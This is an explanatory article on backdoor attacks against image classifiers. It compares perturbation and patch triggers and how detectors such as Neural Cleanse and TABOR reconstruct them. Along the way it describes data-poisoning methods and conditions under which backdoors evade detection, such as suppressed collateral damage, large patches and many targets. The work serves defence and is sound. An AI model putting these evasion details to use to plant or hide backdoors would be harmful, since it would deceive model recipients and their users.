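# Perturbation triggers and patch triggers in neural network backdoors: how they differ, and how each is detected and reconstructed

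## What is a backdoor trigger, and what can the recipient of a model check?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a country's traffic signs. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the network's training so that it returns a label they chose whenever a picture contains a certain change, called the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. The attacker may add a faint pattern to the pixel values or replace the pixels in a small region. This difference matters most to whoever has to find the backdoor, because some of the earliest detectors assume one way of inserting the trigger and may fail if the attacker used another (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*).

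### How a network picks up a trigger

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data. For example, an attacker might take some photographs of stop signs, put a yellow square on each, change the label to "speed limit" and mix them in with the rest. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns pixels into a label) to reduce its errors over the whole collection. Apart from the square, the altered photographs look like ordinary stop signs, so the network can match their false labels only by letting the square outweigh everything else. The same weights still classify photographs without a square by the sign's shape and colour.

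Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg ran this experiment in *BadNets* (2017), and the stamped trigger in later research is based on it. Their networks classified more than 90% of stop signs that had a sticker on them as speed-limit signs. They also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In one of the traffic-sign networks, they found three groups of neurons in the last layer that extracts visual features that were active only when the trigger was in the picture.

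Blended patterns date from the same year. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a second image into the whole of a photograph at partial opacity. They worked with a face recogniser for 1,283 people and a training set of around 600,000 photographs. Adding 115 altered ones, with a pattern of random noise as the trigger, was enough for the network to identify 97.43% of triggered faces as the person they had picked. (Relabelling is common but not essential. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, also describe "clean-label" attacks, in which the altered training images keep their correct labels.)

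Any recipient of a model would first check its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that it labels correctly. This check reveals very little about backdoors, since ordinary test images contain no trigger. The backdoored face recogniser of Chen and colleagues scored 97.82% on clean faces, against 97.83% for the same network trained without the altered photographs. Gu and colleagues trained 90 backdoored digit readers, one for each pairing of a digit to misread with a digit to return instead. Their error rates on clean digits were at most 0.17 percentage points above the normal network's, and in a few cases slightly lower.

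In their traffic-sign experiments, the backdoor did lower accuracy on clean images. With a picture of a bomb as the sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, though the average over all signs fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%. A recipient can't see this drop without an honestly trained version of the same network to compare against, which they don't have.

### Source class, target class and attack success rate

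The target class is the class that the backdoor makes the model predict. A source class is one whose images the attacker wants to redirect to the target, and a source and a target together form a class pair. In the all-to-one setting, every class except the target is a source, so any sign with the square is classified as a speed-limit sign. In the one-to-one setting, there is only one source, so only stop signs are supposed to change. An attack can also use any number of sources in between. A model with K classes has K(K − 1) class pairs, which is 90 for the ten digits and 1,806 for a set of 43 traffic signs.

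The settings are less distinct in practice than in theory. A network trained to assign stop signs with a yellow square to the attacker's chosen class will often assign other signs with the square to that class too, even though it wasn't trained to. Yang and colleagues call this collateral damage and cite earlier measurements of high rates in ordinary one-to-one attacks. It helps defenders because it leaves more of the backdoor to find, but an attacker can suppress much of it, which makes the backdoor considerably harder to detect.

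Attack success rate (ASR) is the standard measure of how well a trigger works. It is the percentage of test images from the source class or classes that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is applied. If the model assigns 950 of 1,000 such images to the target class, the ASR is 95%. The count should exclude images that already belong to the target class. The formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues includes them because it covers the whole test set, so with ten equally common classes a useless trigger would score about 10% on any accurate model.

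An ASR also applies only to a particular trigger strength. Chen and colleagues measured their 97.43% with a noise pattern at 50% opacity. With the same network, the pattern succeeded on 53.74% of faces at 20% opacity and on 1.83% at 10%. They counted only predictions with a probability above 0.85, so a lower threshold could have given higher figures. Defenders compute the same rate for triggers they reconstruct from a suspect model, but it is harder to judge how much a high value proves.

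### What the recipient has to work with

Anyone who has the training images can search them for unusual ones. *BadNets* already addressed the case of people who can't, because they outsourced the training or downloaded a finished network. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) groups defences by when they act: during training, on the finished model before use (post-training detection), or during use, when a defender can screen incoming images.

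IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the largest public effort to detect backdoors, a programme called TrojAI. The programme gave priority to finished models from the outset, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories and see little or none of the data used to train them.

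*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) set out the assumptions about the defender that most later work has kept. The defender has the whole model, including its weights, and a small, independently collected set of clean, labelled images from every class. The defender has no training data and no example of the trigger, and doesn't know which class is the target or how many classes are sources. The paper also rules out retraining the model on the clean images, because there are usually too few of them and the defender may lack the computing power.

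Recent papers differ slightly in what they assume the defender has. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) deals with classifiers adapted from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and gives the defender about 1,000 unlabelled images that need not resemble the model's subject matter. Some detectors use no real images. All of these methods depend on the weights, which under these assumptions hold the only trace of the attack.

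The recipient is unlikely to find a trigger by testing patterns at random. A square of four by four pixels, each either black or white, has 65,536 possible patterns. It can be placed in 841 positions on an image of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes about 55 million candidates for one patch size, without counting colours. A pattern similar to the trigger may not work either. When Chen and colleagues tested their networks with patterns or glasses other than those used in training, the success rate was 0%.

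### Searching with gradient descent

Access to the weights gives a defender a better method. Training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. A defender can use the same calculation on the pixels of an image. They hold the weights fixed, choose a suspected target class, and calculate how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the probability of that class. They then adjust the pixels slightly to raise that probability, and repeat. After some tens or hundreds of steps, the model's predicted class may well have changed.

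The defender adjusts a single change that is shared by all the clean images in the search. At each step, the computer averages the target-class probability over those images and adjusts the shared change to raise that average. The defender wants more images to switch to the target class, but the number that switch moves in jumps and has no slope to follow, so the search uses the probability instead. Xiang and colleagues stop the search once a set fraction of the images has switched, for instance 80%.

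This search differs from making adversarial examples because it looks for one change that works across many images. An adversarial example is a single image with a small, often invisible alteration that makes a model mislabel it. The model need not have been tampered with, and Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious program. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind much of the work on stamped triggers, says that a trigger works on arbitrary images, while an adversarial alteration has no effect on images other than its own.

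A single pattern can also fool an untampered network on many different pictures, and *BadNets* already cites such "universal" perturbations. Xiang and colleagues draw a more reliable distinction, based on the pattern's size. In an honestly trained network, moving every image of one class to another class with the same added pattern takes a much larger pattern than moving a single image does. In a backdoored network, a small pattern is enough for the class pair that the attacker chose, because the attacker's own trigger is such a pattern. The defender therefore searches for the smallest pattern that works for each possible target class, or for each class pair, and checks whether any is suspiciously small.

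### How small is suspiciously small?

The size of a change can be measured in several ways, which can rank the same changes differently. For example, a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), could be changed by a small block that shifts 16 pixels by 0.5 each, or by a faint haze that shifts all 1,024 pixels by 0.01 each.

| Measure | How to compute it | Block | Haze |
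|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | count the altered pixels | 16 | 1,024 |
| l1 | add up the absolute changes | 8 | 10.24 |
| l2 (Euclidean length) | square the changes, add them, take the square root | 2 | 0.32 |
| l-infinity | take the largest single change | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The block is 64 times smaller than the haze in l0, but the haze is about six times smaller than the block in l2, and their l1 sizes are nearly equal. The triggers that Xiang and colleagues describe differ in the same way, with "global" patterns that change most of the image at a very small l2 and "local" ones that change a few pixels at a moderate l2. A detector that searches for the smallest trigger therefore has to use a particular measure of size, and the choice favours one kind of trigger over the other. Wang and colleagues use the l1 size of a mask that marks which pixels the trigger overwrites, which is the number of those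 pixels if the mask is all-or-nothing. *CLIP-Inspector* limits the l-infinity size.

After reconstructing a trigger for each class and measuring its size, the defender needs a rule for deciding which triggers are abnormal. A common rule uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). If the triggers for a five-class classifier have sizes 20, 85, 100, 110 and 130, their median is 100. Their distances from the median are 80, 15, 0, 10 and 30, and the median of those distances, 15, is the MAD. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation for normally distributed data and gives 22.2. Each trigger's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 22.2, which is about 3.6 for the trigger of size 20 and 1.3 for the one of size 130. Wang and colleagues flag a class when its index exceeds 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median, so they would flag only the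 first class here.

A test based on the mean and standard deviation would have missed the small trigger. The five sizes have a mean of 89 and a standard deviation of 37.5, so the small trigger is only 1.8 standard deviations below the mean. With so few values, one outlier pulls the mean towards itself and increases the standard deviation, but it barely changes the median and the MAD.

The threshold of 2 tends to produce more false positives when there are many classes. On a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues flagged the true target and 23 classes that were not targets. Chance alone could account for that many, because about 2.3% of the values in a normal distribution, or 29 out of 1,282, are more than two standard deviations below the mean.

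The rule also assumes that most classes are clean, as Wang and colleagues state. Gu and colleagues built a digit reader in which the trigger made the model read every digit as the next one up. Every class in such a model is a target, so a small trigger for one class would not stand out, because the others would be small too.

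## How does adding a perturbation differ from stamping a patch?

A defender searching for the smallest trigger must first decide what kind of change to search for. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) describes the major kinds of image trigger with two formulas, one for adding a pattern to a picture and one for replacing part of it. In both formulas, x is the clean picture and x' is the picture with the trigger. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each pixel in a colour picture has three values, for red, green and blue.

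### The formulas, term by term

For a perturbation trigger, the attacker adds a fixed pattern v:

x' = clip(x + v)

The pattern has one number for each value in the picture, so for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels it has 3,072 numbers. Adding a positive number brightens, adding a negative one darkens, and adding zero changes nothing. Some of the sums fall outside the allowed range of 0 to 1, so the last step, clipping, sets anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0.

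For a patch trigger, the attacker replaces some of the pixels:

x' = (1 − m)x + mu

The colours of the patch are in u, and the mask m marks where the patch goes. The multiplication works pixel by pixel, and each number in the mask applies to all three colour channels of its pixel. The formula gives the original pixel x where m is 0 and the patch pixel u where m is 1. The result always lies in the allowed range, so it doesn't need clipping.

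The patch formula can also take this form:

x' = x + m(u − x)

Stamping a patch is therefore a kind of addition too, but the amount added, m(u − x), depends on the picture underneath. A perturbation adds the same v to every picture, except where clipping limits the change. We can also write a perturbation as a patch that covers the whole picture, with u = clip(x + v), but then u is different for each picture. The two formulas are interchangeable for a single picture, but they differ when one fixed trigger has to work on many pictures, which is what the attacker wants and what the defender searches for.

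A patch's position can also depend on the picture. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2019) let the mask vary between photographs so that, for example, a pair of glasses always sits on the face.

### Two pixels as an example

Suppose that a picture has a dark pixel at 0.1 and a bright pixel at 0.9, and that each trigger below covers both.

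| Trigger | Dark pixel | Bright pixel | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Perturbation, v = 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 (1.1 before clipping) | 0.7 |
| Patch, u = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Blend, u = 0.7 at 20% opacity | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The perturbation brightens the dark pixel by the full 0.2, but the bright pixel reaches its maximum value after only 0.1. The patch brightens the dark pixel by 0.6 and darkens the bright one by 0.2. This gives both pixels the same value, which erases any detail the picture had there.

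A graph of a pixel's new value against its old one also shows the difference. A perturbation gives a line with a slope of 1, shifted up or down by v and flat where clipping applies. A patch gives a flat line at u. The blend gives a line with a slope of 0.8.

Because a perturbation keeps the original detail, a defender who knows v can subtract it. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) point out in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that this restores the picture exactly if no value hits a limit when v is added. Otherwise, each restored value differs from the original by at most the largest number in v. In the table, the bright pixel would come back as 0.8 instead of 0.9.

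They used this to clean training sets. Subtracting the reconstructed pattern from an altered training image tends to return it to its original class, while a clean image usually keeps its label. After they removed the images this test identified and retrained the network, the attack succeeded at most 4.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Subtraction can't recover what was under a patch, because the patch overwrote pixels of 0.1 and 0.9 with the same value, 0.7.

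### Where the two kinds meet

A strong enough perturbation can act as a patch. Adding v = 1 to a few pixels and clipping the result makes them white whatever their original values, and v = −1 makes them black. This works for any patch whose red, green and blue values are all 0 or 1, such as a pure yellow square. It doesn't work for a mid-grey patch, because v would have to be +0.4 for a pixel at 0.1 and −0.4 for a pixel at 0.9.

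Imitating a patch like this takes a large v. A white square of five by five pixels needs v = 1 in 75 places, so the l2 norm of v is about 8.66. In one experiment on 32 by 32 pixel images, Xiang and colleagues found that class pairs without a backdoor needed a perturbation with a norm of about 1.24 on average. A defender looking for an unusually small v would therefore not find this one suspicious.

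This may explain why their additive search failed on patch triggers when they ran it on the pixels but succeeded when they ran it on the features the network computes from them. A weaker v might also have activated the backdoor without turning the square fully white, but the search evidently didn't find one small enough to stand out.

The two kinds of trigger are also identical on a black background. If a pixel is 0 in every picture, adding 0.27 gives the same result as replacing it with a grey of 0.27. Xiang and colleagues noted in their 2022 experiments that this applies to MNIST, the standard handwritten digit dataset, and to a similar dataset of clothing pictures, because both have large black areas. They placed their small triggers for these pictures in the corners, where the pixels were likely to be black, and made no separate patch triggers. A detector that finds such a trigger might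 still fail on either kind when the background varies, so a good result on MNIST is weak evidence of which kinds a method can handle.

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) uses one equation for patch and blended triggers and changes only the mask, which is all-or-nothing for a patch and fractional across the whole picture for a blend. If the opacity is a everywhere, the formula becomes x' = (1 − a)x + au, so the attacker fades the photograph by a fraction a and then adds the fixed pattern au.

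So a blended trigger is partly a perturbation, but the fading makes its effect depend on the photograph. At 2% opacity, the fading subtracts between 0 and 0.02 from each value, with brighter values losing more, while the pattern adds at most 0.02. Making the blend fainter shrinks both parts together, so the dependence on brightness never becomes negligible compared with the pattern.

### Which trigger is smaller?

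Researchers also measure the size of the two kinds of trigger differently, often using the l2 norm of v for perturbations and the l1 norm of the mask for patches. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), a detector for attacks with any number of class pairs, treats both formulas as cases of one general trigger function but chooses the size measure to suit the kind of trigger.

Suppose a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is mid-grey, with every value at 0.5. One trigger is a white patch of five by five pixels. Another is a faint chessboard, which adds 0.0051 to all three colours of every other pixel. The patch formula could also produce this chessboard by painting the same pixels white at an opacity of 1.02%, since 0.0102 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.0051.

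| Trigger on the grey picture | Pixels changed | Largest change | l2 size of the change | l1 size of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 25 | 0.5 | 4.33 | 25 |
| Added chessboard | 512 | 0.0051 | 0.20 | has no mask |
| Chessboard in faint white paint | 512 | 0.0051 | 0.20 | 5.2 |

The patch changes 75 values by 0.5 each, so its l2 size is the square root of 75 × 0.25, or 4.33. The chessboard changes 1,536 values by 0.0051 each, so its l2 size is about 0.20. The l2 size and the pixel count rank the two triggers in opposite orders, as they did for the block and the haze in the earlier example.

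The l1 sizes in the mask column don't show how many pixels a trigger touches. The painted chessboard touches half the picture, but its mask has an l1 size of only 5.2, much smaller than the patch's, because each pixel adds only about a hundredth. If the mask had to be 0 or 1 at each pixel, covering the same pixels would give it an l1 size of 512. The l1 size also doesn't measure how much the picture changes. A mid-grey patch on this picture would change nothing but would still have a mask of size 25.

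Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues' search for stamped triggers, allows fractional masks, so it could in principle find something like the painted chessboard. But the painted chessboard matches the real one only on mid-grey pixels. The white paint adds about 0.0092 to a pixel at 0.1 and about 0.0010 to a pixel at 0.9, while the real chessboard adds 0.0051 to both. A network that learned the real pattern might not respond to such an uneven copy.

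Even when size is measured the same way, a trigger that is small for one set of pictures may not be small for another. In 2022 experiments by Xiang and colleagues, reconstructed masks were generally larger for pictures of 96 by 96 pixels than for pictures of 32 by 32, whether or not the class had a backdoor. A cutoff chosen for one picture size would therefore not suit the other.

### Local and visible triggers

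Many perturbation triggers are faint and cover the whole image, and many patch triggers are bright and confined to one corner, but the formulas don't require this.

A perturbation can be confined to a small part of a picture. In the same 2022 experiments, Xiang and colleagues used local perturbations shaped like an L, an X, a cross and a small square, and one that brightened a single pixel. Most of these added 50/255, or about 0.2, to the affected values, while their patterns for the whole picture added only 3/255, or about 0.012. Their patches on 32-by-32-pixel pictures were three pixels by three. A perturbation can therefore cover about the same area as a patch, but the original detail still shows through it.

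A perturbation trigger can be visible, because nothing in the additive formula limits the size of v. In one 2019 paper, Xiang and colleagues used two chessboard perturbations, one with an l2 size of 0.2, which people couldn't see even when they looked carefully, and one with an l2 size of 1.2, which careful viewers could see. The other confusion, that perturbations are invisible and patches are visible, comes partly from the research itself. Xiang and colleagues' other 2019 paper, on perceptible backdoors, divides triggers into "imperceptible" patterns, which are usually added, and "perceptible" objects, which replace pixels. This division describes what attackers usually do.

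The l2 size isn't a perfect guide to visibility either. One trigger in that paper changed four pixels and had an l2 size of 0.6, three times that of the faint chessboard, but was visible only under careful scrutiny. The patch formula can also produce a practically invisible trigger, such as a watermark blended at very low opacity.

Many patches are visible but look as though they belong in the picture. To attack a pet-breed classifier, Xiang and colleagues put a tennis ball into photographs of chihuahuas and labelled them as Abyssinian cats. In another attack, they put a rainbow into photographs of aeroplanes and kept the ones where it appeared in the sky. An attacker who needs the patch to look plausible can use only some classes as sources, since a rainbow would look odd under water. With a faint perturbation, the attacker can use pictures of any class.

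A faint pattern may need more altered training images. According to Xiang and colleagues, a few images or a few tens are enough when the trigger is a plausible object, while an imperceptible perturbation takes hundreds. A defender who has the training data would then have more altered images to find, though each would be harder to recognise by eye.

### Does the trigger have to stay in the same place?

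How a perturbation differs from a patch depends more on how the attacker trained the network than on the formula. In one experiment, Xiang and colleagues put a butterfly in the bottom left corner of every altered training image, then tested the network with the butterfly in various positions, using 1,000 images for each position.

| Position of the butterfly | Images assigned to the target class |
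|---|---|
| Same corner as in training | 99.7% |
| One row higher | 47.8% |
| One column to the right | 14.4% |
| Random | 4.1% |

When its position varied during training, the butterfly trigger had a success rate of 98.0% at random positions. Seven other objects tested in the same way had success rates from 84.0% to 99.3%. A patch that a defender reconstructs in one corner may therefore work elsewhere too. A trigger that is always in the same corner is easier to find in the training data, because the pixel values in that corner are unusually similar across the altered images.

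Attackers normally add a perturbation at the same position every time. The position could matter a great deal for a chessboard pattern, because shifting it by one pixel moves every increase onto a pixel that the original left unchanged. Training on shifted copies might make a network more tolerant of shifts, as it did for the butterfly.

A patch can also be a physical object, such as the yellow Post-it note in *BadNets*. Abbasi and colleagues cite experiments in which sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts often worked as triggers but were sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. A faint perturbation is better suited to digital files, because few physical objects could brighten every other pixel of a photograph by half a percent.

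### What survives image processing?

Xiang and colleagues tested whether their visible objects still worked after being damaged. With strong random noise added to the object (standard deviation 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), success rates across nine attacks ranged from 38.0% to 99.9%. With the object cropped to the central 64% of its area, they ranged from 40.0% to 96.0%. With only the central 36% left, five of the nine attacks fell below 50%.

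They conclude from these tests that visible triggers are robust, but the evidence is fairly good for some objects and weak for others. The noise did not reduce the success rate of a combined bug and butterfly, but it reduced the rainbow's from 96.4% to 46.9%. The sunglasses withstood the noise well, but their success rate fell from 93.3% to 40.0% after the milder cut.

Blurring can damage a perturbation much more than a patch. Xiang and colleagues describe an earlier defence for people who have the training data. It blurs groups of suspicious images and checks whether the network changes their labels, since blurring probably destroys the added pattern.

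A chessboard pattern is an extreme case, because every two-by-two block of pixels contains two that the pattern brightened and two that it didn't. Averaging over such blocks turns the pattern into a uniform brightening of half the strength. The same blur leaves most of a five-by-five white patch completely white and softens only its edges.

However, this difference comes from how fine or coarse the pattern is, which needn't depend on whether the trigger is added to the picture or replaces part of it. A perturbation that varies slowly across the picture would survive the blur almost unchanged, while a single-pixel patch would lose three quarters of its contrast.

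Saving a picture can also alter a very faint pattern. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, and 0.0051 is about 1.3 levels, so rounding would reduce the chessboard to one level per pixel. Xiang and colleagues did not round in their 2019 experiments and let pixels take any value in the range. The patterns of 3/255 in their 2022 paper are exactly three levels, so saving them without compression would not change them.

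### Why warping and filters are different

In both formulas, each new pixel value depends only on the old value of the same pixel, and plotting new against old gives a straight line except where values are clipped. Geometric warps and similar changes don't work this way, and Abbasi and colleagues put them in a separate category called transformation triggers.

Some photo filters fit the formulas. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 is a perturbation, and tinting it with a uniform sepia colour is a blend. But a filter that takes the square root of every value doesn't fit. It turns 0.1 into about 0.32 and 0.9 into about 0.95. The new values plotted against the old ones form a curve, so no fixed v, and no fixed combination of m and u, can reproduce the filter on all pictures. A filter that turns a colour photograph grey doesn't fit either, because each new value depends on all three of the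 pixel's old colour values.

A detector may still succeed if the mismatch is small. Xiang and colleagues tested a trigger that multiplied every other pixel by 1.02, which fits neither formula because the slope is slightly above 1. Their additive search detected it, evidently because the change was at most 0.02 per value and a fixed pattern could approximate it closely enough.

Warping is a bigger departure because it moves pixels. For example, a warp might shift a row with the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 one pixel to the right, with another 0.1 coming in from the left. The row becomes 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Only the third pixel changes, by −0.8, because it lies on an edge. In a plain area, the same warp would change nothing. The change at each pixel depends on its neighbours, and only the set of shifts stays the same from picture to picture.

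In the warping attack that Popovic and colleagues studied, the attacker draws a small grid of random shifts, scales it and stretches it over the whole picture. Of two detectors designed for patches, one performed close to chance and the other did better than chance only on handwritten digits. Popovic and colleagues separated the warped models from the clean ones perfectly by searching for the grid of shifts instead. However, they took the possible grid sizes from the paper that introduced the attack, and a defender who didn't suspect warping would have had no reason to run that search.

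## How is a stamped patch reconstructed from the model?

A defender who suspects a stamped patch must work out what it looks like and where it goes. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) searches for both at once. Most later patch detectors build on this search or try to avoid its weaknesses.

### Searching for the mask and the pattern together

Neural Cleanse uses the patch formula, x' = (1 − m)x + mu. The defender picks one class t as the suspected target, then searches for one mask m and one pattern u that make the model classify clean images from all the other classes as t. The attacker's mask contains only zeros and ones, but the search allows every value in between because gradient descent moves in small steps and couldn't jump from 0 to 1.

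The search minimises this loss, averaged over the clean images:

loss = −log p(t | x') + λ‖m‖₁

Here p(t | x') is the probability that the model gives to class t for the stamped image. The term −log p(t | x') is near zero when this probability is near 1, and it grows as the probability falls. The l1 norm ‖m‖₁ adds up the mask values, and λ sets how much each covered pixel adds to the loss. If λ is 0.01, uncovering one fully covered pixel lowers the loss by 0.01. A fall in the target-class probability from 0.99 to 0.98 raises the loss by about the same amount, so the search tends to uncover any pixel whose removal would lower the probability by less than that.

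Nobody knows the right λ in advance. If it is too low, the mask stays larger than necessary, and if it is too high, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images switch to the target class. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) give a rule for this in *TABOR*, a refinement of Neural Cleanse. They start with small penalty weights, run the search and measure the share of images that switch. If the share reaches a set threshold, they multiply the weights by a fixed step. Otherwise, they divide the weights by it. They repeat this until the penalties settle.

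The defender repeats the search for every class. The success rate is nearly the same each time, so the classes differ mainly in mask size, and the defender uses the MAD test to find any mask that is unusually small.

Scanning every class takes a long time when there are many. For the face recogniser with 1,283 people, each class took 14.6 seconds on average and the whole scan took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues shortened it by running a few steps of the search for every class, then finishing it only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and 100 random ones, which were used to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. This scan took 1.3 hours and still found the target class. It also flagged nine uninfected classes, compared with 23 in the full scan.

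### How well did the reconstructions match the real triggers?

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and clean versions of them. Four had a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger, covering roughly 1% of the picture. One of these models read handwritten digits, one recognised traffic signs, and two identified faces, from sets of 65 and 1,283 people. The other two backdoored models came from earlier work called Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to strongly activate particular neurons. Both identified faces from a set of 2,622 people. One trigger was a square and the other resembled a watermark, and each covered 7% of the picture.

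All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean models were below 2. The reconstructed triggers had success rates above 97.5%, compared with just over 97% for the weakest of the attackers' own triggers. The reconstructions' slightly higher success rates are unsurprising, because the search optimises for success directly, while the attacker's trigger was a fixed shape that the network had to learn.

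Their sizes and positions varied more:

| Model | Original mask (l1) | Reconstructed mask (l1) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 | same |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | same |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | same |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 | same |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | different |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | different |

For the first four models, the reconstructions looked roughly like the white squares, although some had missing pixels and those for colour pictures had many non-white pixels. Wang and colleagues say this is because the network may not have learned the square's exact shape and colour, and because the penalty removes any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor. For the Trojan Attack models, the search found a much smaller pattern elsewhere in the picture that also activated the backdoor.

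The mismatch matters when a defender uses the reconstructed trigger to repair the model. Wang and colleagues switched off the neurons that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. In the traffic-sign network, switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer reduced the original trigger's success rate to nearly zero. In the Trojan Attack model with the square, the same repair reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

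Retraining was more reliable. They stamped the reconstructed trigger on some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained each network on them briefly. The original trigger then succeeded at most 6.7% of the time in each of the six models. But training the two Trojan Attack models on clean images alone also reduced the success rate, to 10.9% and 0%, so those two results are weak evidence of the reconstruction's quality. The four models with white squares are better evidence, because training on clean images alone left the trigger's success rate above 93%.

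### Large patches and multiple targets

Neural Cleanse can miss a large patch even when its search works. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the picture. The reconstructed mask grew with it, and beyond 14 by 14 it was no longer clearly smaller than the masks for clean classes. They could detect patches covering up to 39% of the picture on the face dataset, which has 1,283 classes, but only 18% on the digit dataset, which has ten. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, because a model with more classes tends to need larger masks for its clean classes, so the mask for a large trigger can still be noticeably smaller.

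Backdoors in several target classes cause a similar problem. In the traffic-sign network, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoor. The search still reconstructed the right trigger for each, and all their masks were smaller than those of the clean classes. But there were too many small masks for any to count as an outlier. A defender who looked at the reconstructed patterns could have noticed the triggers.

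If several patches lead to the same class, each reconstruction run finds only one. When a traffic-sign model had nine triggers, each a white square in a different position, Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct a trigger and retrain the model three times before every square's success rate fell below 5%.

### Why the search gets stuck

Multiplying the mask by the pattern causes other problems. Changing a pixel's colour u affects the picture in proportion to the mask value m, and changing m affects it in proportion to u − x. Suppose the real patch is white but the search starts with a dark colour at one of its pixels. Raising the mask there would make the pixel darker and less like the patch, so the search lowers the mask. Once the mask is near zero, the colour hardly affects the picture, so the search may never change it to white.

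The result is a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a much better one exists elsewhere. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) plotted the loss of Neural Cleanse around a good solution and found several local optima.

Tao and colleagues also searched a clean CIFAR-10 network ten times for a trigger that makes it classify aeroplanes as dogs, and found that a large share of the mask values were faint, between 0 and 0.1. One of these triggers touched 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of the test images. When they erased its faintest pixels first, the success rate began to fall quickly once about 150 pixels were left. Most of the 725 were therefore dispensable, but the trigger still needed many more pixels than the 39 that their own method used to reach 83%. The l1 penalty allows this because it depends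 on the mask's total opacity, not on the number of pixels touched.

When Xiang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 for their 2019 paper on perceptible backdoors, they had to choose λ carefully. Otherwise, they got either a small mask that didn't send enough images to the target class or a large pattern unrelated to the real trigger. They set one λ by hand for each attack, though, so adjusting it during the search might have avoided some of these failures.

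Clean models can also produce small masks, which causes false alarms. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows a clean traffic-sign model with two similar-looking classes. A small patch resembling the central symbol of one sign made the model confuse the two, so Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor.

### TABOR: penalties for implausible triggers

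Guo and colleagues tried to keep the search from returning false triggers. They ran the basic search on a clean and a backdoored traffic-sign network, looked at the false triggers it returned, and wrote a penalty for each common fault.

| Fault in the reconstruction | What the penalty measures |
|---|---|
| Too large | the size of the mask, and any colour left in the pattern outside the mask |
| Scattered | squared differences between neighbouring values, in the mask and in the colour outside it |
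| Covers the traffic sign itself | the error in recognising the true class after blacking out the masked area |
| Includes pixels that do nothing | the error in predicting the target class from the trigger alone, on a black background |

They also replaced the mask size in the MAD test with a score that combines five logarithms. The score adds the logarithms of the trigger's area and roughness, then subtracts the logarithms of three rates: how often the trigger works, how often the model recognises the picture with the masked area blacked out, and how often the essential part of the trigger works by itself. A low score suggests a real backdoor. Because the score uses logarithms, doubling the area raises it by the same amount as halving the trigger's success rate.

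The F1 score measures how closely the reconstructed area overlaps the real patch, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Across 20 backdoored traffic-sign models, the average score was 0.64 for TABOR and 0.45 for Neural Cleanse. TABOR did better with plain squares (0.77) than with a Firefox logo (0.50). On larger ImageNet photographs, TABOR's scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.96.

Guo and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor in these tests and raised a false alarm on the clean traffic-sign model. Wang and colleagues had detected white squares of similar sizes on the same dataset, so the outcome may depend a good deal on how the network was trained and the search set up.

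TABOR's penalties help only if the attacker's trigger fits the assumptions behind them. Guo and colleagues considered only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of pictures. Xiang and colleagues object that a visible trigger can be dispersed, or can sit in the middle of the picture, as glasses on a face or a sticker on a stop sign would. The penalty for covering the object would make the glasses or the sticker harder to find.

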